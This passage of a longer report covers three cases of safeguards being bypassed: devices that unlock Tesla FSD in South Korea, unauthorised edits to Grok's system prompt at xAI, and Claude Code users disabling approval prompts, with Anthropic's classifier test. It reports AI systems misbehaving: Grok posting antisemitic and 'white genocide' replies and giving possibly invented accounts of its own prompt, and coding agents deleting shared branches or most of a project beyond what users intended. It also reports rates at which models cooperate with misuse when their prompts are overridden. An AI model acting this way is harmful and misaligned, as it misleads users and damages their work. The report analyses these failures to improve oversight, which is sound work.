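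- **Early April:** Tesla was disabling FSD remotely on altered cars in several countries, as Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reported.
- **23 April:** The ministry announced that it had asked the police to investigate. Remote disabling had sharply reduced the number of attempts but had not ended them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*.
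- **27 October:** Police in Seoul said they had booked 80 people and seized 21 devices, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. The suspects had bought devices abroad or built their own.

The police sent the cases to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges, according to *중국산 테슬라에 ‘FSD’ 몰래 켰다…80명 무더기 송치* in the newspaper Segye Ilbo.

It is unclear how many people unlocked FSD. The ministry had counted 85 attempts in South Korea by 28 April. By October, 93 unlocked cars had been found and blocked there, or about one in 2,000 of the country's China-built Teslas, but this count omits any car that escaped detection. ThreatCluster's *Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles*, a summary of an article on the car website Autoevolution, gives a much larger figure. That figure is for the whole world, so it does not show that owners altered 100,000 cars in China, and neither Tesla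 nor any regulator seems to have confirmed it.

### What Korean law forbids

Article 35 of South Korea's Motor Vehicle Management Act forbids arbitrarily changing, installing, adding or deleting software that may affect a vehicle's safe operation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $15,000). Because the software only has to be capable of affecting safety, prosecutors presumably don't need to prove that an unlocked car drove badly. The ministry also considers that an unlocked car fails the safety standards under Article 29, which makes it illegal to drive.

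Approved software updates come through the manufacturer. Before an update, the carmaker must check that the affected functions work normally and meet safety standards, and must inform users, according to the law firm Hwawoo's *자동차 사이버보안 관리체계 의무화* (2024). Since August 2025, a company can be fined for failing to send the ministry the required documents before an update, or for sending false ones, according to GCA Korea's *Automotive Cyberattacks Could Lead to Vehicle Operation Restrictions in South Korea* (2025).

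Tesla can't send FSD to every one of its cars in South Korea, because the rules depend on where the car was built. Under the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States, a US-built car that meets US safety standards doesn't have to meet the Korean ones. A China-built car must meet the Korean standards, and none of them fits FSD. The ministry plans to adopt an international rule, UN R171, but it would not cover city driving, according to Jang Jong-tae, a member of parliament whose criticisms appear in Cho (2026), in *[2026 국감] 장종태 "테슬라 18만대 FSD 불가…국토부, 관련 기준 마련해야*. Jang said that of the 16 countries where Tesla offers FSD, only South Korea makes its use depend on where the car was built.

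The ministry has not run any road safety tests of FSD on the exempt US-built cars, according to Segye Ilbo's *[단독] 테슬라 FSD 국내 6000대… 정부 차원 안전성 시험은 ‘전무’* (2026). The ministry says that the trade agreement makes a separate Korean test unnecessary. The exemption therefore doesn't show that FSD is safe in those cars, and the ban on the China-built cars reflects the same lack of evidence rather than proof of danger.

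### Two counts of eligible cars

Reports put the number of Korean Teslas allowed to use FSD at either 4,292 or 47,458. Both figures can be right because they come from different months.

| 2026 | Eligible cars | All Teslas counted | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4,292 | 180,684 | 2.4% | Ministry data, released by a member of parliament |
| August | 47,458 | 229,311 | 20.7% | Carisyou, a car research firm |
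| October | 53,477 | about 237,000 | 22.6% | Figures that Jang presented in parliament |

The April figure consists of 2,708 Model X cars, 1,193 Model S cars and 391 Cybertrucks, according to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. In July, Tesla released a lighter version of FSD for the US-built Model 3 and Model Y. It had sold these cars in Korea before switching to Chinese production in 2023 for the Model Y and 2024 for the Model 3. They probably account for most of the 43,166-car difference between the first two counts. Some October reports give the August figure but still describe the Model 3 and Model Y as China-built and ineligible, which makes the counts look incompatible.

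Many eligible owners don't use FSD. In September, 5,898 cars were using the full version and 16,198 the lighter one.

### Why owners unlocked it

Electrek reports that some owners of China-built cars had already bought FSD even though they couldn't use it. The option cost 9.04 million won (about $6,200) in Korea until August, when Tesla replaced the one-off price with a monthly subscription.

Some owners sued Tesla Korea in December 2024 for refunds of the Full Self-Driving option. On 29 October 2026, two days after the police announcement, a Seoul court rejected the claims of 88 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Seoul court dismisses lawsuit by Tesla owners seeking refunds*. The court found that Tesla had never promised the option would let a car drive without human intervention, that further functions depended on technical progress and regulatory approval, and that Tesla was not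 responsible for regulatory delays. The ruling came too late to explain why owners unlocked the software, but those who sued had waited almost two years for it.

Other owners wanted to avoid paying. One online post promoted a device by saying that the rumours of free FSD were true. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering, told The Investor that a US-built Tesla costs roughly 20 million won more than a China-built one, and that FSD adds another 8 to 9 million. An owner could therefore buy a €500 device instead of spending almost 30 million won extra. The maximum fine is less than that, so it alone would not deter an owner who compared the two figures, though the risk of prison might.

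Repeated delays also made waiting seem pointless. The Dutch vehicle authority's expected approval date had slipped several times before April. By late October, eight EU countries had approved FSD, but a wider EU vote had been delayed until December at the earliest, according to *Domstol* on the Swedish news site Realtid.

In South Korea, Tesla and the ministry blamed each other. Tesla Korea's head told parliament on 8 October that the company had never asked the authorities to test FSD but would cooperate if the government set up a procedure, according to The Korea Times' *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny* (2026). He also said that the ministry had never formally asked for safety data. Two weeks later Tesla applied by email for an exemption for its China-built cars, attaching a two-page technical description and three cover pages from the Dutch approval, according to Lee, in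 *[모빌리티 NOW] 특례 신청 퇴짜… 테슬라 FSD 희망고문 언제까지?*. On 20 November the ministry said that these documents were too little to review, and that Tesla had not properly answered its official requests for safety evidence. The ministry may have made those requests after the hearing, in which case both accounts could be true.

Finally, unlocking was easy because the equipment was already in the car. Tesla installs the same computer whether or not the local regulator has approved FSD, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*. An owner of a China-built car could therefore see a US-built car using a function that only software blocked in their own. As with the machine guards, a stronger lock doesn't remove the incentive to bypass it. Tesla could reduce that incentive by selling FSD only for cars that can use it, or by offering refunds, although neither would stop people who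 want FSD without paying.

### What nobody had tested

Seoul police said they had confirmed safety risks, including the possibility that an unlocked system would misread driving conditions or act against the driver's intentions. The claim seems plausible, but the press reports don't describe any test or crash behind it.

Some evidence comes from approved cars on the same roads. About 30,000 cars in South Korea had driven 92 million kilometres with FSD by October, according to Jang's figures. Tesla's service centres had received two cars that crashed with FSD on. One scraped a wall at 3.9 km/h and needed repairs costing 6.97 million won. The other hit something at 2 km/h after the driver pressed the accelerator, and needed a new number plate for 30,000 won. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system reports mostly smooth performance* (2025), a reporter rode through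 Seoul for nearly an hour without the driver having to intervene on the road, but in an underground car park the car circled and went up and down the same levels in search of the exit.

This record is weaker than it looks, partly because a count based on service centres misses crashes that owners had repaired elsewhere or never repaired. Serious crashes are also too rare for 92 million kilometres to show much about how often they happen. Even zero deaths over that distance would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one fatal crash per 31 million kilometres. At that rate, 30,000 cars each driving 15,000 kilometres a year with FSD on would have about 15 fatal crashes a year. Official permission to use FSD doesn't show that it is safe either, since the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine cases of FSD errors, reportedly including a fatal crash.

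Part of the Korean evidence may still apply to an unlocked China-built car, which has similar hardware and drives on the same roads. But safety evidence is specific to the configuration tested, and none of the approved cars had an unlocking device attached. Nobody has shown that the car still responds correctly to its driver with the device attached, or that it will after Tesla's next update.

FSD may also lack data on local roads in a country where Tesla has not prepared a launch. Tesla began collecting data on Korean traffic signals in 2019, six years before it released FSD there, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving coming soon to a street near you in Korea* (2025). Suppose an owner unlocks FSD in a country without such preparation, where trams have their own signals. The car might drive well for weeks, then treat a tram's signal as its own and enter a junction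 against a red light. After weeks of good driving, the owner would be less likely to be ready to brake.

No crash data for unlocked cars seem to exist. Even good records would be little help in estimating crash risk, because the known group is so small. If each of the 93 Korean cars had driven 5,000 kilometres with FSD on, the total would be 465,000 kilometres, about half a percent of the distance the approved cars covered.

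### Why missing activation records matter

Police said the suspects had also traded tips on how to keep the activation from leaving records in their cars. Tom's Hardware suggests they probably wanted to avoid detection by Tesla. The police did not say whether the methods worked and did not link them to any crash. But such methods could mislead crash investigators.

Suppose an unlocked Model Y drifts out of its lane at a roadworks site and hits a barrier. Investigators need to know whether the driver or the software was steering. Korean law now requires crash recorders in vehicles that the ministry specifies, and IGARR's *Revision of the Rules on the Performance and Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2024) describes draft rules that included passenger cars. These recorders typically store a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data, which can show that the wheel turned left but not necessarily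 whether the driver or the software turned it.

If the car has no record of FSD, investigators may conclude that the driver was distracted. The driver has little reason to correct them, since that would mean admitting a crime. If the software had misread the temporary lane markings, approved cars with the same software would keep the fault, and the crash would count as human error in the statistics.

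If the record shows that FSD was on but not that a device was attached, investigators can blame the approved software instead, as in the warehouse fleet. To avoid both errors, they need to know whether FSD was active, which version was running and whether anything had altered the car. Tesla may have some of this information on its own servers, but investigators would then depend on a company with an interest in the outcome.

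Harsh penalties may make the problem worse, because an owner who faces prison and the permanent loss of FSD has a strong reason to hide the device, particularly after a crash. The authorities could reduce that incentive by treating owners more leniently if they report the device before anyone finds it.

### Is remote disabling a form of quarantine?

Remote disabling stops people from using a suspect system, which is the most urgent aim of quarantine. Tesla could reach cars in several countries within days, without finding the owners or waiting for the police. Many cars went back to basic Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance, so their owners could still drive them. In South Korea, the disabling was more than a private sanction, because it was also part of the cybersecurity procedures that the law requires of carmakers.

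Tesla blocked the altered cars in Korea with a software update. The update may have erased some of the evidence an investigator would need, unless Tesla first saved a copy of the software, settings and logs. Disabling Full Self-Driving also leaves the device used to unlock it in the car until the owner removes it.

Quarantine is also temporary, but Electrek reports that Tesla permanently banned some owners in China from FSD, including people who had paid for it. The safety reason for disabling FSD ends once the owner has removed the device, an inspector has checked the car and the local regulator has approved the system, so a ban that continues after that is a punishment. Tesla also warns that it may refuse warranty repairs even if the device did not cause the damage, which would be a punishment too.

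Critics have raised three main objections:

- **Ownership.** Tesla can wake a car, inspect its software and remove a function without the owner's consent. Both Electrek and Carscoops ask what buyers really own if the manufacturer keeps this power, although Electrek accepts that Tesla was right to use it against these devices.
- **Refunds.** According to ThreatCluster's summary, Tesla will not refund owners whose FSD it has disabled. This is easier to defend against someone who never paid than against someone who bought the option and might have been able to use it legally after a later approval.
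- **Notice.** Electrek says that Tesla revoked access without warning. But Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Tesla had sent many owners emails and app notifications that warned them not to use the devices, and the Korean ministry had issued a public warning. Owners therefore had general notice, but apparently no chance to dispute a particular finding before Tesla acted.

Owners have no chance to object, which matters most when Tesla is wrong. If its software mistook a harmless accessory for an unlocking device, an innocent owner would lose a function worth thousands of dollars. Tesla could keep the safety benefit and answer much of the criticism by disabling FSD at once, keeping a copy of the logs, telling the owner what it had found, and letting someone outside the company review any permanent ban.

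The Korean government can itself order restrictions on vehicle use when a cyberattack or threat poses a serious risk. Such an order would at least come from a public body, but it could take the whole car off the road, which seems excessive if disabling one function would be enough.

### Why US law treats owners differently

The main US federal rule on disabling vehicle safety equipment does not apply to individual owners. Section 30122 of Title 49 of the US Code, known as the "make inoperative" rule, bars manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling a device or design feature installed to meet a federal safety standard. An owner who disconnects an airbag at home may still break state law, and a garage that does it for the owner generally breaks the federal rule.

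Section 30122 also covers only what a federal standard requires, whereas Korea's Article 35 covers any software that may affect safe operation. No federal standard specifically governs systems like FSD, so even a garage that unlocked one might not break the U.S. rule unless it also disabled something a standard requires.

US regulators have therefore concentrated on sellers. In June 2018, NHTSA ordered the company behind Autopilot Buddy, a product that suppressed Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers, to stop marketing and selling it in the United States. Stopping a seller can keep a device out of thousands of cars, but it doesn't stop people from building their own, as some of the Korean suspects did. South Korea's law applies to those people, but someone has to identify them first, and privacy law restricts the authorities' access to data from individual cars.

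Electrek accuses Tesla of a double standard over these products. Tesla CEO Elon Musk repeatedly shared videos by a prominent FSD promoter who, according to Electrek, was evidently using a device to suppress the attention warnings. Electrek says suppressing the warnings is arguably more dangerous than unlocking FSD in an unapproved region. That seems right if the unlocked car still monitors its driver, because a Level 2 system relies on the driver to catch its mistakes.

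## Grok: staff who changed a live chatbot's instructions

In February and May 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission, according to the company. Users of the social network X noticed both changes before xAI said anything about them. In July 2025 another change, which xAI did not call unauthorised, led Grok to praise Hitler. xAI develops Grok and also runs it on X, so it is both the provider and the operator.

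### How one line reaches every conversation

A chatbot's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. For each reply, software combines the system prompt, any context the product adds (such as other posts in a thread on X) and the user's message into one text, and the model generates a reply to all of it. If an employee edits the system prompt, replies generated a moment later can follow the new version, without anyone retraining the model or users installing anything. Changing the weights would take far more work, as the section on language models explains.

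A system prompt can substantially change how a chatbot behaves. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a collection of blog posts by a software developer, reports that OpenAI used only written instructions to build ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of giving it. xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards, alongside safety training and filters, because they instruct Grok to refuse certain criminal requests. An employee who edits a prompt to change Grok's tone may therefore also be editing a safeguard.

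The effect of adding a line to a system prompt is hard to predict. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't precisely understand these prompts, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Newer models may follow their prompts more closely, but that includes bad instructions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an automated test of whether the model would cooperate with misuse while acting as an agent. Grok 4 broke the rules in 16% of cases, whether or not the testers overrode its system prompt. Grok 4.20 broke them in 18% of cases with its prompt intact and 32% with the prompt overridden. The danger depends on the task, since Grok 4.20's violation rate was about zero in a simpler test that used single requests and put the attack in the system prompt.

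Safety tests of a chatbot are therefore partly tests of its prompt. xAI evaluated Grok 4.1 with the system prompt it used in production, according to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), so a rewritten prompt would need new tests.

### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources

The February change added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Several X users found the instruction and posted about it, according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). They could find it because xAI did not stop Grok from revealing its prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He did not say how long the instruction had been live.

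Babuschkin said an employee made the change, thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. If this is accurate, the change was an unofficial fix. The employee may have been trying to stop Grok from repeating claims that seemed unfair, and did so by hiding a whole category of evidence from the model.

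Outsiders could check the wording of the instruction, which Babuschkin confirmed, but they had only his word for the employee's motive and Musk's lack of involvement. Babuschkin also said the system was working as it should. It did help users find the fault, but nothing had stopped one person from changing a public product alone.

### May 2025: South Africa in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples in which users asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Users posted screenshots, and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced the replies.

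Grok appeared to work normally the next day, according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI said late on 15 May that it had investigated and reversed the change. The altered prompt was therefore live for less than two days, but xAI did not say when it reversed the change.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented an existing review process. xAI did not name the person, publish the altered text or explain how they got past the review. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the change was a political act, a protest or a failed experiment, and so whether it was an unofficial fix at all.

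Grok gave conflicting answers when people asked about its behaviour. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claims. Later it produced what it said was an instruction to treat them as real and bring them up even in unrelated conversations. That would explain the behaviour, but a language model can invent a plausible instruction or repeat one from posts about the incident. The February instruction was more credible because an xAI co-founder confirmed it.

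The missing text also made later faults harder to explain. When a user asked about the Holocaust, Grok expressed doubt about the accepted figure of six million Jewish deaths. At first xAI did not say whether the answer was connected to the altered prompt, according to The Decoder (2025). It later blamed the unauthorised change. Outsiders could not check that explanation without knowing what the altered prompt contained and whether it was still live when Grok answered.

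### July 2025: a change that xAI did not call unauthorised

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepares the text for the Grok bot on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. On 8 July the bot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

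In its 12 July apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the old code had made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones. The company said it had removed the code and redesigned the system, and that the cause was independent of the underlying model. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, however, Musk wrote the same day that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's political behaviour through the system prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model.

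Both explanations could be partly right. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, argued that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into such behaviour. If so, the old instructions triggered the posts, but weak safety training allowed them. xAI's apology explains why the bot's behaviour changed that day but not why the instructions could change it so easily.

| | February | May | July |
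|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | One line about sources | An instruction on a political topic | Code that restored old instructions |
| Permission | None, according to xAI | None, according to xAI | xAI did not call it unauthorised |
| Time live | Not stated | Less than two days | 16 hours |
| What outsiders could check | The instruction itself | The unrelated replies | The antisemitic posts |
| What rested on xAI's word | The employee's motive | How the change got past review | The cause of the posts |

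The July incident is good evidence that permission alone doesn't make a change safe. xAI's staff apparently had authority to update the code, as Knight Capital's staff had authority to change their trading software, and in both cases old code caused a problem that nobody had caught by testing. The February instruction would have been just as misleading if a manager had approved it, so requiring permission helps only if somebody must examine the change before granting it.

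Three incidents can't show whether approved changes are safer on average. xAI has presumably made many approved changes to Grok's prompts that caused no scandal, and nobody outside the company knows how many unapproved ones went unnoticed.

### What xAI's remedies could catch

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change the prompts without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The July incident began less than eight weeks later.

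**Compulsory review** addresses the February and May incidents most directly. A second person would probably have questioned an instruction to protect the company's owner from criticism. But xAI already had a review process in May, so the new one would help only if the software blocked the release of unreviewed prompts. xAI did not describe its new checks or say whether anybody reviewed the July update, which changed code that feeds the prompt rather than the prompt itself. A reviewer who reads only the prompt file could miss such a change.

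**Round-the-clock monitoring** can shorten an incident but can't prevent one. Even with the promised team, the July update stayed live for 16 hours. The bot may have behaved normally for some of that time, so the shutdown may have come less than 16 hours after the first bad post. A team that watches for sudden changes in topic should quickly find a fault like the one in May, when the bot made claims about South Africa in replies about baseball. It would have more trouble detecting the February change, which made answers incomplete without making them look strange.

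**Published prompts** let people outside the company look for problems, including ones its managers approved. This worked well on 15 July 2025, when xAI changed Grok 4's prompt because the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company posted the edits on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so readers could judge whether the fix was sensible. Willison (2025) quoted the new line, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

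Publishing Grok's prompts did not let outsiders identify the instructions behind the antisemitic posts a week earlier. Willison had first suspected a line in the public prompt that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI's apology instead blamed other instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. According to Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that text had never appeared in the public prompt history.

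### Whether the public copy stayed current

xAI was still publishing prompts in November 2025. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, along with text that xAI adds for customers who connect their own software to Grok. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

The updates then seem to have stopped. A January 2026 news report, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, found that xAI had last updated Grok's public safety instructions two months earlier. At the end of May, the page *grok-prompts* on the tracking website SourcePulse showed no change to the public prompts for about six months. During that period, xAI released Grok 4.20 in its consumer apps. It seems unlikely that xAI used an old prompt for the new model, partly because Grok 4.20 has a mode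 in which several agents work together. It is unclear whether xAI updated the public copy later in 2026.

Users can't easily check whether a published prompt matches the live one. They can ask the chatbot to print its prompt, but the answer may be incomplete or invented. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, would not reveal its prompt. Willison later added that this might have been a display fault, and that a prompt another user obtained might have come from a web search. He suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it releases a new prompt. Employees then couldn't forget to update it, but outsiders would still have to trust that xAI had connected the two systems properly.

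xAI's written policy doesn't require any of this. xAI (2026), a risk framework that took effect on 30 June, still lists system prompts as a safeguard and counts insiders among the threats to its security. It does not mention publishing prompts or reviewing changes to them. It also lists events that may prompt a new safety evaluation, such as an updated model or a serious incident, and a prompt change is not specifically among them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F for governance and a D for information sharing, although those grades cover much more than prompts.

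### An approved route for a prompt change

An approved route need not be slow. Suppose that an xAI employee thinks Grok relies on poor sources when it answers questions about politicians. The change could go through these steps:

1. **A second reviewer.** The employee writes down the new line and the reason for it. Someone else must approve both, and the release software rejects any prompt without that approval, whoever wrote it.
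2. **Tests before release.** The team runs the old and new versions on the same questions, including many that have nothing to do with politicians. It tests the whole text that the model will receive, with real threads from X, because old code or hostile posts can alter the result.
3. **Gradual release.** The new version answers 1% of conversations at first, then 10%, then all of them.
4. **A log.** It records the full text, the author, the reviewer and the time. Each reply also carries the number of the version that produced it.
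5. **A fast return.** The previous version stays ready, so that one command can restore it. The team keeps the faulty version for investigators.

Reviewing a prompt change and testing it catch different faults. If a new prompt brings South Africa into 1% of unrelated answers, a test of 300 questions has about a 95% chance of exposing the fault. The same test would probably miss the February instruction, which mattered only when sources discussed misinformation by Musk or Trump, but a reviewer could spot that instruction in seconds. In July, reviewing the new code might not have been enough, because the update brought back old instructions that were harmful. Testing on threads that contained extremist posts would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

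Gradual release limits the damage from faults that pass both checks. If a bot writes 100,000 replies an hour, a bad prompt that stays live for 16 hours affects 1.6 million replies. If the prompt is used in only 1% of conversations, it affects 16,000. That is still enough replies to compare automatically with the old version's, so the team should be able to find the fault much sooner.

The log would also have helped with the Holocaust answer in May, because xAI could have used a version number on the reply to show whether the altered prompt had produced it. Investigators could then have run the same question through both prompts several times, since a chatbot's answers vary, and compared the results.

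In an emergency, staff may not have time to test a new instruction. They can instead restore the previous version or switch the bot off, as xAI did in July. Restoring the previous version should need only one person's approval, because that version has already been tested. Any new wording can then go through the full approval process while the public uses the old version.

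## Coding agents: users who switch off approval prompts

Coding agents ask for permission before they run commands or change files, and many users stop reading the requests or switch them off. In a test by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, people approved 86% of dangerous commands. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on several of its plans. Most of the evidence for that decision comes from Anthropic itself.

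### Why a coding agent asks

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act on a developer's computer. The developer describes a task, such as fixing a failing test, and the model picks an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one session can run to hundreds of these steps, all with the developer's access rights. This means the agent can delete anything the developer could.

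Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what a command will affect, follow malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. In one example, adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop such a command.

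### When switching off prompts is tampering

Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using this mode outside isolated environments, but the company still offers it. A freelance developer who turns it on for their own project is using a setting the vendor permits. That may be unwise, but it isn't tampering unless a client's rules forbid it.

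An employee also needs the employer's permission to skip approval prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, considered skipping prompts too dangerous to allow. A Nuro engineer who skipped them anyway would be tampering.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either used the no-prompts mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with no prompts. Anthropic does not say how many of these users had an employer who forbade this, so the figures don't measure how common tampering is.

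Turning off a safeguard can do as much damage when it is allowed as when it is forbidden. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of another agent, Cursor, who turned off its delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. It takes this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them. But the rate alone doesn't prove that, because if 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads them all and refuses only the harmful ones will approve 98%. The rise could also mean that the agent was making fewer bad requests.

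Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This is weak evidence too, because people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

Surveys are somewhat more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Focusing on those requests is a sensible use of limited attention, and it would also produce a high approval rate.

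*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. It was higher among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%, against 43% of those who did not), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warnings about the danger may therefore do little by themselves. Both surveys relied on volunteers to describe their own habits, and people may overstate how careful they are.

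Paying attention to a prompt also doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what matters. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but it shows only the script's name, not what the script will do. Zhong and colleagues, whose paper introduces a system called YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

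Like the FDA's device reports, these are counts of complaints and can't give a failure rate. The 80 reports are 28% of the total. If prompts made no difference and about a quarter of all sessions ran without them, as in Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, about a quarter of the reports would come from those sessions. The two figures cover different products and periods, so they don't establish whether prompts work.

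### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's test avoids the main problem with approval rates, because every participant received a command they should have refused. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its *classifier*, a second model that judges whether an action should go ahead.

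| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so a human check after the classifier would have added little in this test. Anthropic published the 800, the 6 and the numbers blocked, and the other figures were calculated from these by subtraction.

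People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but the drop could also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since a tester who clicks through everything gets there sooner. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

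The company also doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the examples it had used to develop the classifier, the classifier had an advantage. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March post partly fills this gap by reporting that an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

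That earlier version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the command as destructive but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for it. Such cases are probably harder than the "clearly dangerous" commands in the August test, so the 89% may overstate how well the classifier performs in everyday work.

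Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing than its test. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode. The comparison also depends on what share of sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. If they had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, reversing the result.

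No independent group seems to have repeated the test. The closest experiment is Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these. That is much lower than the 86% in Anthropic's test, but the prompts were few and in plain language, and the actions were mostly mild.

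In a second group, a model reviewed each action first and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped. Participants approved 46% of those seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably stricter. A third group set their own rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about.

### Replacing the prompts with a classifier

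Anthropic's response was *auto mode*, in which the classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. The agent can read files and edit project code without review. For riskier actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

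Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. At first it stayed optional for enterprise customers so that their administrators could review it. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new versions started in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

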